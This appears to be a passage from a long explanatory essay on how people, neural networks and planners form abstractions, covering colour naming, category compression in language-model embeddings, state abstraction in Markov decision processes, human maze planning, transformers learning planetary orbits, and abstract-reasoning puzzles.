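*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) later extended the approach to names for household objects and animals. It was then extended to grammar, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists studies of grammatical person, words like "this" and "that", and tense markers.

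Speakers don't calculate mutual information, so something else must push languages towards the limit. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to signal to the other which colour it had been shown. The networks' vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but this depended on the signals being separate, like words, rather than continuous. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, had networks both learn from the previous generation and communicate with one another. The two processes together produced human-like systems more clearly than either did alone.

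### Do language models compress better than people?

Colour is unusual in having a well-tested map of how people perceive it, which furniture, fruit and clothing lack. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to compare how people and language models compress everyday categories. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's typicality experiments and a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, then examined the items' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, in more than 40 models.

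They first used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size. The evidence is less consistent at the input layer, where the main text gives an average of about 0.45 but most of the scores listed in the appendix for individual models and datasets are below 0.15. All the models beat chance at their best layer, so they do recover some of the human boundaries, but roughly at best.

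The models captured typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues checked whether a category's more typical members have embeddings closer to the embedding of its name, so that "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Word2Vec, a much older and simpler system, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The test is narrow because it measures only one kind of closeness between embeddings. A model might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked.

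The most striking claim in the paper is that models compress *better* than people do. Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group),

where X is the item, C is its group and β is 1. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, and the researchers concluded that models favour statistical efficiency while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer in meaning.

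This comparison heavily favours the k-means clusters over the human categories. The distances in the formula require embeddings, and the only embeddings in the study come from models, so the human categories are scored using a model's embeddings. K-means also tries to minimise the average squared distance to the centre, so for the same number of groups, the human categories can have a smaller distortion only if k-means gets stuck on a poor solution. They could still score better on the other term, which depends only on the sizes of the groups.

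Which of two groupings is more efficient depends on how the items were arranged beforehand. Suppose a model places four animals along a line according to how often they appear in texts about flying, with eagle at 0, bat at 1, dog at 10 and ostrich at 11. K-means puts the eagle with the bat and the dog with the ostrich, and scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A zoologist's grouping into birds and mammals scores 1 + 25.25 = 26.25. Now place the animals by ancestry, with eagle at 0, ostrich at 1, bat at 10 and dog at 11. The zoologist's grouping now scores 1.25, and the K-means grouping from the first line scores 26.

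The balance also depends on the embeddings' scale. Doubling every number in an embedding quadruples the distortion but leaves I(X; C) unchanged, so β = 1 balances the two differently across models unless researchers first put the embeddings on a common scale. Models with a lower L don't seem to be more capable. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, although 13 models are too few to detect a modest one.

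So the comparison shows only that human categories differ from the groups that are most compact in a model's embeddings, which the overlap scores had already shown. It can't show that human categories are inefficient. The suggestion that people trade efficiency for flexibility may be true, but the study doesn't test it.

A fairer comparison measures people and models in a shared space. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this for emotions by having both judge the same scenarios on the same scales. The models separated the emotions more sharply than people did. Telling two emotions apart took the equivalent of about three or four scales in the models' answers, compared with nine in people's. This supports a weaker version of the claim by Shani and colleagues, that models' categories can be tidier than human ones, but it doesn't imply that tidier categories are efficient.

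In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 language models to name the 330 colour chips in English, and compared the results with the limit that Zaslavsky and colleagues had calculated from human perception. Many models had simpler naming systems than English speakers do. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English, though some large ones did poorly. By this measure, people are close to optimal and many models fall short, which is nearly the reverse of what Shani and colleagues reported. The results are compatible because the two studies use different standards for what a good category should preserve.

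Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether the models were just repeating patterns from their training data. They gave four of the better models a few chips, described only as lists of "features" and labelled with random made-up names, and had them name the rest. A sample of the answers became the examples for the next round. Over the rounds, all four models turned the random systems into more efficient ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 produced systems as varied in complexity as human languages, while the other three settled on simple ones. Learning alone was enough here, whereas the networks of Carlsson and colleagues also needed conversation. The models must therefore have some inductive bias towards efficient categories, but Imel and Zaslavsky don't know whether it comes from the training text, the instruction training or the models' size.

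### Relevant to what?

The main objection to all these theories is that somebody must first specify what is relevant. If wind is likely on A and C mornings and unlikely on B and D mornings, the best grouping for someone who wants to fly a kite is A with C and B with D, which kept nothing about rain. Once Y is fixed, the bottleneck calculates the unequal weights that Watanabe's theorem calls for, but it can't be used to choose Y. Shani and colleagues had no Y and used closeness in the embeddings instead, which brought back the arbitrary choice of distortion that Tishby and colleagues had set out to avoid.

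Tishby and colleagues reply that the relevant variable is often available. A company that builds speech recognition has transcripts, and a biologist who studies how proteins fold has a database of their shapes. This is a good answer for engineers with a definite task, but it is less help in explaining how a child, who has no such task, comes to group animals into kinds.

Causal states offer a more general answer by treating the whole future of the observations as relevant, so no one has to single out rain or wind. Someone still has to choose what to observe, though. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, the causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps everything useful for predicting the chosen observables, and a different choice can give different states. Predicting every future reading from every weather station would also require a forecaster to remember a great deal that doesn't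 matter for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Goodman's riddle is also a problem for causal states. The proofs about them assume that probabilities stay the same over time, but a record of newly mined emeralds can't stay constant past 2030 in both "green" and "grue" terms. We can use the theory to find the best summary in either vocabulary, but not to determine which vocabulary will keep giving accurate predictions.

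Another reply, developed in the theory of natural latents, is to treat information as relevant when many separate parts of the data share it. A more practical approach is to ask what the summary is for. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* trains pairs of artificial agents on three goals at once: success at a task, information about what the speaker saw, and a simple code. Success at the task then helps determine which distinctions get a word. This approach requires choosing what to achieve instead of what to predict, and the two can require different distinctions. For example, a person may need an umbrella on two mornings with quite different chances of rain.

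## Good for planning: keeping only what changes the decision

Suppose a person loses 1 point for the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella and 5 points for getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home then loses 5 times the chance of rain on average, so the person should carry it whenever that chance is above 20 per cent. Mornings with a 30 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of rain therefore call for the same action. This person can use a summary that merges the two mornings and decide just as well, even though the summary is not sufficient for predicting rain.

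Most plans involve several choices, and each affects the next. Whether a driver turns left or right determines which streets she can take afterward, so a planner has to compare whole courses of action.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states the task can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

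*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) uses Thomas Dietterich's taxi game. The taxi drives on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger is either at one of four marked squares or in the taxi, and wants to go to one of the four. A state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's place and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi can move in four directions, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down, and gains 20 for a delivery. When the taxi tries to move, it slips sideways a fifth of the time.

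A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy picks the action with the highest value, where the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action's value therefore includes the later rewards the agent can expect if it keeps acting as well as possible.

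The passenger's destination doesn't affect what the taxi should do until the passenger is on board. A driver who ignores it until then has 200 states to consider instead of 500. But the destination does affect the value of each state from the start, because a longer trip takes more steps.

### What the merged states have to share

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman set out five conditions under which an abstraction might merge states. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise what each condition guarantees. Each condition in the table is looser than the one above it, so it allows larger groups of states. The last column concerns Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent acts, sees what happens, and shifts its estimate of the action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

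| States in a group share | Does planning with the groups find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, and the chance of moving to each group | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under the best policy | yes | yes |
| a best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| a best action | not always | not always |

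Walsh and colleagues compare the last three conditions in a small grid world. Besides its position, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible settings. Changing either one only loses points, and the loss from changing the colour depends on the colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action, but it can drop the counter. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. If *d* is 100, each position corresponds to 10,000 states in the full task, 100 in the first abstraction and one in the second.

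When the method required only a shared best action, it also dropped one of the two position coordinates. This gave the smallest description, but planning with it produced a worse policy.

### Why the best action is not enough

An example simplified from Jong and Stone shows what goes wrong. An agent starts in a hall with a red button and a blue button. Pressing red earns nothing and opens room A, where either button earns 3 points. Pressing blue earns 1 point and opens room B, where blue earns 1 and red earns nothing. The agent should press red first, for a total of 3 instead of 2.

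Blue is a best action in both rooms (in A it ties with red), so an abstraction can merge them under the loosest condition. The merged room has a single value, v. From the hall, red appears to be worth 0 + v and blue 1 + v. Blue looks better whatever v is, so the agent presses it and loses a point every time. More practice can't correct the mistake, because the agent has no way to record that one room is better than the other.

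The merged description is enough to carry out the best policy once someone has found it. Finding that policy takes more information, because the agent has to compare the states its actions lead to.

A change of goal causes a similar problem. Suppose the person with the umbrella also has to carry a heavy box, which raises the inconvenience to 2 points. The umbrella is now worth carrying only if the chance of rain is above 40 per cent. Someone who remembers that the chance of rain was 30 per cent can work out that the umbrella should now stay behind, but someone who remembers only "umbrella morning" can't. The strictest condition in the table gives more protection, but it also refers to rewards, so rewards under a new goal may depend on a distinction that all these abstractions have dropped.

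Jong and Stone found a safer way to use the loosest condition. They put each abstraction inside an extended action, roughly "carry on for a while without looking at the destination". The agent learns when to choose this action as it would any other, so it can learn to avoid it where ignoring the destination does harm. The extended action also has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, which lets the agent escape from a bad abstraction.

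Discovering the abstraction took a lot of training. Jong and Stone had a program learn the whole game 25 times, at about 75,000 steps each, to find out that the destination doesn't matter before pick-up. An agent that has already solved a task has little need for a simpler version of it, so the effort is worthwhile only if the abstraction makes other, similar tasks easier.

### Starting coarse and refining

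Exact conditions like those in the table are too strict for most real tasks, just as exact sufficiency is too strict for most real data. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies abstractions that merge nearly equivalent states.

How near is near enough may depend on how much the agent has learned. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, starts from the observation that infants learning to walk seem to tackle a coarse version of the problem first, such as staying upright and reaching a parent. He proves that an agent's error in estimating values is at most

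(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified task. Abstraction error measures how much the merged states differ in ways that affect reward. With γ = 0.9, a learning error of 2 and an abstraction error of 0.5, the limit is 25. Eliminating the learning error without changing the abstraction would lower it to 5. Once learning error has fallen to 0.5, the limit is 10, and half of it comes from the abstraction. Rosas's rule is to switch to a finer abstraction at about this point.

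He also applies the idea to actions. "Advance the free leg" is one abstract action, but it means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left when the right is planted. In tests on small problems, the method came close to the best possible performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions. However, the method needs an estimate of how different the merged states are, so the agent must know something about the details it ignores.

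### Which obstacles belong in the plan?

People seem to simplify a new task within seconds. A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that a planner actually reasons with, and Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose a formula for its worth:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

VOR stands for "value of representation". Here π_c is the planner's best plan for the simplified task c, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and |c| is the number of elements the planner had to consider. A plan that works in the simplified task can fail in the real one. For example, someone who forgets about the couch when planning how to drag a coffee table across a room may trip over it.

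In an invented maze, the goal is six squares to the right of the start and six squares up, and each step loses 1 point. The maze has seven obstacles. One is a wall four squares high, immediately to the right of the start. The other six are in places where no sensible route goes.

A planner who ignores all seven treats moving right and moving up as equally good and picks between them at random. Beside the wall, a move to the right fails and wastes a step. This happens on average once in each of the four squares next to the wall, so the trip takes an average of 16 steps. A planner who accounts for the wall goes up past it first and takes 12.

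| Obstacles in the construal | Average steps in the real maze | Obstacles considered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| the wall | 12 | 1 | −13 |
| one of the other six | 16 | 1 | −17 |
| all seven | 12 | 7 | −19 |

Considering every obstacle gives a perfect route but the worst score in the table. The ranking depends on the assumption that considering an obstacle lowers the score as much as taking a step. If considering each obstacle lowered the score by 5 points, ignoring them all would be best, at −16, compared with −17 for considering only the wall. The theory doesn't set the size of this penalty relative to a step, just as the information bottleneck doesn't set β.

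In Ho and colleagues' model, people choose better-scoring construals more often, but they don't always choose the best one. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it.

### What people remember of a maze

To test these predictions, Ho and colleagues had people steer a blue circle through mazes on a computer screen. Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with a fixed cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, which changed from maze to maze. After each maze, participants saw it again with one obstacle highlighted and rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware they had been of that obstacle.

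In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 161 people's ratings of 84 obstacles in 12 mazes. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ratings were on average 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The researchers also split the obstacles by whether their predicted chance of being in the construal was above 50%. This split matched a similar split of people's ratings fairly well (an effect size of 0.52, conventionally considered large). In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished after the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. The increase in ratings per standard deviation was only slightly smaller, at about 0.11.

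A simpler explanation for these results could be that people just remember the obstacles they passed, since obstacles that affect a route are often next to it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four more mazes with obstacles that matter to the plan but are far from the best path. For example, an obstacle may block what looks like a short cut, so someone who notices it will go another way and never come near it.

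The researchers also used a stricter memory test in these mazes. Seventy-eight people saw two obstacles in different places and had to say which one had been in the maze. For each standard deviation increase in the model's predictions, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.9. They then compared the model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the path, from the start and from the goal. Removing the construal model from the combined analysis worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

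Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. In one, 88 people looked at each maze for as long as an earlier participant had, while watching for a red dot. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. If looking and moving explained what people remembered, these groups should have remembered the same obstacles as the planners. The controls accounted for little of the model's effect on accuracy but much of its effect on confidence, reducing that effect from 0.10 to 0.04 on the rescaled scale. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence that planning itself shapes memory.

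In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The model again predicted which ones people would uncover, both in the original mazes (167 people) and in the four new ones (179 people).

The model describes which construals are good but not how anyone finds them. To calculate its predictions for a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program listed all 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, made a plan for each and tested it in the full maze. They say this is not meant to describe what happens in people's heads. A person who did this would save no effort, since planning once with all seven obstacles would be much quicker.

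### Building the construal during planning

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people avoid this problem by adding details only when they run into them. Their model starts with an almost empty map, containing the circle, the goal and the central cross. It then repeats these steps:

1. Plan a route using only what is on the map.
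2. Imagine taking the next step, and look at that spot in the real maze.
3. If something is in the way, add it to the map and plan again from there.
4. Forget obstacles that have not mattered for some time.

In the invented maze, suppose the model first simulates going straight to the right. It hits the wall immediately, adds it and finds a route upwards without adding the other six obstacles. But if it first simulates going all the way up and then right, it reaches the goal in 12 steps without adding any obstacles, including the wall. A just-in-time planner may therefore leave out the wall by luck, whereas Ho and colleagues' formula includes it because a planner who doesn't know about it might go straight to the right.

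This also explains how people can remember an obstacle far from their path. They may have imagined taking the shortcut, realized the obstacle blocked it, and changed their minds.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and ran new experiments in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of bumpers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's behaviour.

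| Behaviour | Just-in-time model | Ho and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| recalling obstacles in the four new mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| uncovering obstacles in the original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| uncovering obstacles in the four new mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| recalling bumpers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| recalling bumpers in scenes that separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The new model did clearly better when people had to uncover the obstacles, but the comparison is not quite fair, because people can't know which hidden obstacles matter before looking. Looking as the need arises is then almost the only sensible approach. When people could see the whole maze, the two models did about equally well and made nearly the same predictions.

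The last row is the most informative, although the experiment had only 50 participants. Some scenes contained a bumper that the ball was sure to hit but that didn't affect which of five buckets it landed in. Others contained a bumper that the ball would hit only about half the time, but that would change the bucket if it did. Ho and colleagues' model, which Chen and colleagues adapted to this task, predicts that people will remember the second kind and ignore the first, but people remembered the first kind better. Chen and colleagues had fixed their own model's settings in the previous experiment, so they could not have adjusted them to fit this result.

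People therefore keep both what changes the decision and whatever else they had to think about to reach it, probably because they can't tell that a bumper makes no difference until they have imagined the ball hitting it. Ho and colleagues' formula still works as a standard for judging a construal afterward, and people came close to that standard in the mazes.

The shortcut has few drawbacks. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model included fewer obstacles on average than Ho and colleagues' model. Chen and colleagues scored several methods on route length, computation and the number of obstacles considered, and theirs did best under most weightings of the three. One exception was that when computation counted heavily and remembering obstacles counted little, it was better to put everything on the map at the start.

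These tasks suit the method because only one object moves, things affect each other only when close, and the whole scene stays in view for checking. A person planning a trip across their home town, however, can't look at the streets in advance. Chen and colleagues expect that people in familiar places rely partly on what they already know, and that a full account would combine both approaches.

### Abstractions for machine planners

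Engineers have traditionally written abstractions for planning programs by hand. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o instead. They gave it a detailed planning problem in a formal language, a short description in English and the purpose of the abstraction, and asked it to write a simpler problem that served this purpose.

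Some tasks required merging alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb, into "book accommodation". Some required merging a sequence, such as entering a username and then a password, into "log in". Others required dropping a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. GPT-4o made almost no errors when dropping details, but made more when merging alternatives or sequences. It was also better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the facts those actions change.

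GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what newer models can do. But even a perfect model would need to be told the purpose, because, as Banihashemi and colleagues note, the same problem generally has several abstractions, each suited to a different use. The view from a hotel room is irrelevant to someone who only needs a bed near the airport, but it may matter most to a couple on their honeymoon.

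A household robot needs to track different things for different instructions. To "bring the red book on the table to the sofa", the robot must track where the book is and whether it is holding the book, but it can ignore the vase nearby. If it stored only this abstraction, it could not plan how to fetch the vase when someone asked for it next. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a system that keeps a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene and builds a much simpler description from it for each instruction. The system also updates the model when the robot moves something, so that the next plan doesn't start from an outdated map.

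Keeping the detailed scene takes more storage than any single task requires, but it lets the robot replace an abstraction that left out something important, provided the robot notices the omission and its cameras recorded the missing detail.

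## What neural networks abstract from raw data: the case of planetary orbits

An engineer can decide which details a robot should track for each instruction. A neural network that learns only to predict raw data gets no such guidance, and we can't tell from accurate predictions which abstraction it has formed. Planetary orbits are a good test case because two quite different physical descriptions both predict them well.

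### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force

In the early 1600s the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. The planet speeds up as it nears the sun, so that the line joining them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To predict a planet's position, an astronomer fits an ellipse to its past positions and uses the equal-areas rule to calculate how far along the ellipse the planet will have moved.

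Isaac Newton started from the pull between the two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration. If the positions come at short, equal intervals, and the strength of the sun's pull is known, two positions are enough to predict the next:

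next ≈ 2 × present − previous + (interval)² × acceleration.

A planet circles the sun at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where the sun's pull at distance r accelerates it by 1/r². With the sun at (0, 0), the planet's last two positions, 0.2 time units apart, are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without the pull, it would continue straight to (1.020, 0.199) in the next 0.2 time units. The pull shifts it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 toward the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

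Someone who fitted a circle to the planet's past positions would make the same prediction. But if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's formula would give (1.000, 0.199), and further steps would show the planet leaving permanently, because its speed would now be just enough to escape. The fitted circle can't predict this because it is based only on positions from before the change. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, and Kepler's ellipses follow from it.

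Kepler's and Newton's descriptions group cases differently. A planet stays on the same ellipse throughout its orbit, while the force on it keeps changing. Two planets of equal mass on different ellipses are subject to the same force when they pass through the same point. To predict a planet's next position, Kepler's description also needs the planet's place on the ellipse, and Newton's needs its velocity. Given these and the sun's mass, an astronomer can calculate either description from the other. A network that predicts positions well could therefore be using either.

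### Good at orbits, bad at forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a *token* (one item in a fixed vocabulary), and trained the network to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

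To find out which abstraction these predictions relied on, they devised the *inductive bias probe*. A few examples never determine the answer in every new case, so how a learner generalizes from them depends on which cases it treats as alike.

1. Choose a candidate description of the underlying state, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in Newton's theory.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on that state.
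3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset, which means training it further, and record its answers to new inputs.
4. Repeat with many such datasets and compare the answers.

Vafa and colleagues use two measures when the number of states is limited and the answers are yes or no. The first is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state. The second is how often it gives different answers to inputs in different states. Both range from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Both are necessary, because a network that always answered "yes" would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

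Because orbits vary continuously, the researchers checked whether the network gave similar answers for planets in similar states. Across 100 small datasets, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. After training on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of systems the program returned

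F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂).

Four other samples produced four other formulas, three of which leave out the distance. The task was feasible, since the same program found Newton's law all five times with a simple method that used the true states and copied from the two most similar examples.

The formulas shouldn't be taken literally, because the program could use sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and would have returned some formula even for predictions without any pattern. Five unrelated formulas are good evidence that the network had no stable force law. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample.

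### Boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on two simpler worlds. In one, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions, and it can't move past either end. All the networks learned to predict legal moves without error. They did well on the probe when the line was short and worse as it got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same answer in the same state and 0.68 for giving different answers in different states. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

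The other world was the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. This seems to be partly because the networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal next. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. The transformer was also worse at distinguishing two boards that allowed the same moves (0.46) than two that didn't (0.63).

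This grouping is coarser than causal states, which merge two pasts only if every later sequence has the same probability. On the five-position line, the second and third positions allow the same three moves, but only one step left is possible from the second position, while two are possible from the third. A network that had lost this distinction would soon have made illegal moves. The distinction must still have been available, at least in the record of past moves, but the probe shows that the network made little use of it when learning something new. The transformer may have done worse because it can look back over the whole record, whereas an LSTM has to carry the position forward in its summary.

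The probe's scores also call for some caution, because a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as good as the trained one on both measures. Yet when both learned to judge whether black or white had more tiles, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. Training had taught it something useful about the board that the probe's two scores did not reflect.

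### Did the test destroy what it was measuring?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network and may erase the knowledge it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, fitting a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict the force. On new systems unlike the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already computed part of what was needed to predict the force.

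They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance, and they attribute this to the narrow dataset, in which every star had the same mass. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger force experiment by Vafa and colleagues used stars of many different masses and didn't produce Newton's law either.

Even if the force can be read from a network, the network may not use forces to make its predictions. A network that fits ellipses also has to keep track of the planet's position, and the force can be calculated from that position and the masses. So both findings can be right. The trained network contained a good deal of information about force, but that information didn't guide what it learned next.

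### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and changed the training in three ways.

Liu and colleagues first examined the tokens, which are numbered bins of position. Before training, a network cannot tell that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, because each bin starts with its own random list of numbers. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, these lists formed only a rough map of space (R² of 0.86), on which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A formula from Liu and colleagues' simpler simulations implies that ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. They call the poor map a deal breaker, because nobody can work out an inverse-square force without accurate distances. This may be too strong, since the network predicted positions very accurately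 and its later layers may have held a better map than the lists did.

Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removed the need to learn a map, but each predicted position became an input for the next prediction, so small errors now grew until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own prediction errors. With the right amount of this noise, it predicted more accurately than the token version for every amount of training data they tried.

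These two changes produced Kepler's description instead of Newton's. The last change limited how many past positions the network received as input. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the force.

| Past positions visible | Fit for the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

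The network given more positions also predicted better, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

This is the clearest evidence that accurate prediction doesn't determine which abstraction a network learns. Networks of the same kind, trained on the same orbits for the same task, learned to represent different quantities depending on how much of the past orbit they were given. The network with the smallest error had learned Kepler's description.

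It is much weaker evidence that networks can discover laws. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs two, and they looked for force because they knew it mattered. They admit that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. In their defence, the restriction assumes only that the next moment depends on the recent past, which is a reasonable first guess about most physical systems. It contains nothing about inverse squares or even the sun. But nobody would have arrived at the restriction from prediction error alone. A researcher who had never heard of Newton could look for the shortest window that still allows fairly good predictions, much as causal states use the least memory, but would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

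The two-position window also works only because every sun in these simulations had the same mass. If the masses vary, it takes at least three positions to measure how much the path bends, and so how hard the sun pulls. The stars in the data from Vafa and colleagues varied tenfold in mass, so a two-position window would have prevented accurate prediction there.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they only examined its internal states and did not test it on new problems. A network trained with only one solar mass has had no chance to learn what happens when the mass halves. Video models train on richer data, and *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that those trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees.

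### Puzzles with a hidden rule

A correct answer to a puzzle can also come from more than one abstraction. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models can now solve most of the puzzles in the first two versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

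In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' correct answers rested on the intended rules. They gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the grid. In one puzzle the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary number that encoded their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

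OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the puzzles in this text form, compared with 73 per cent for people. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's correct answers. The comparison is not quite even, because people saw pictures and had no number codes to exploit, and about a fifth of the rules people gave were missing or too unclear to classify. When o3 worked from pictures, it drew the right grid for only 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, so accuracy can also understate how well a model grasps the rules.

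The same researchers also replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the first version of ARC fell from about 79 to 65 per cent. This change would not lower the accuracy of someone who relied only on the intended rules, unless the symbols were harder to read.

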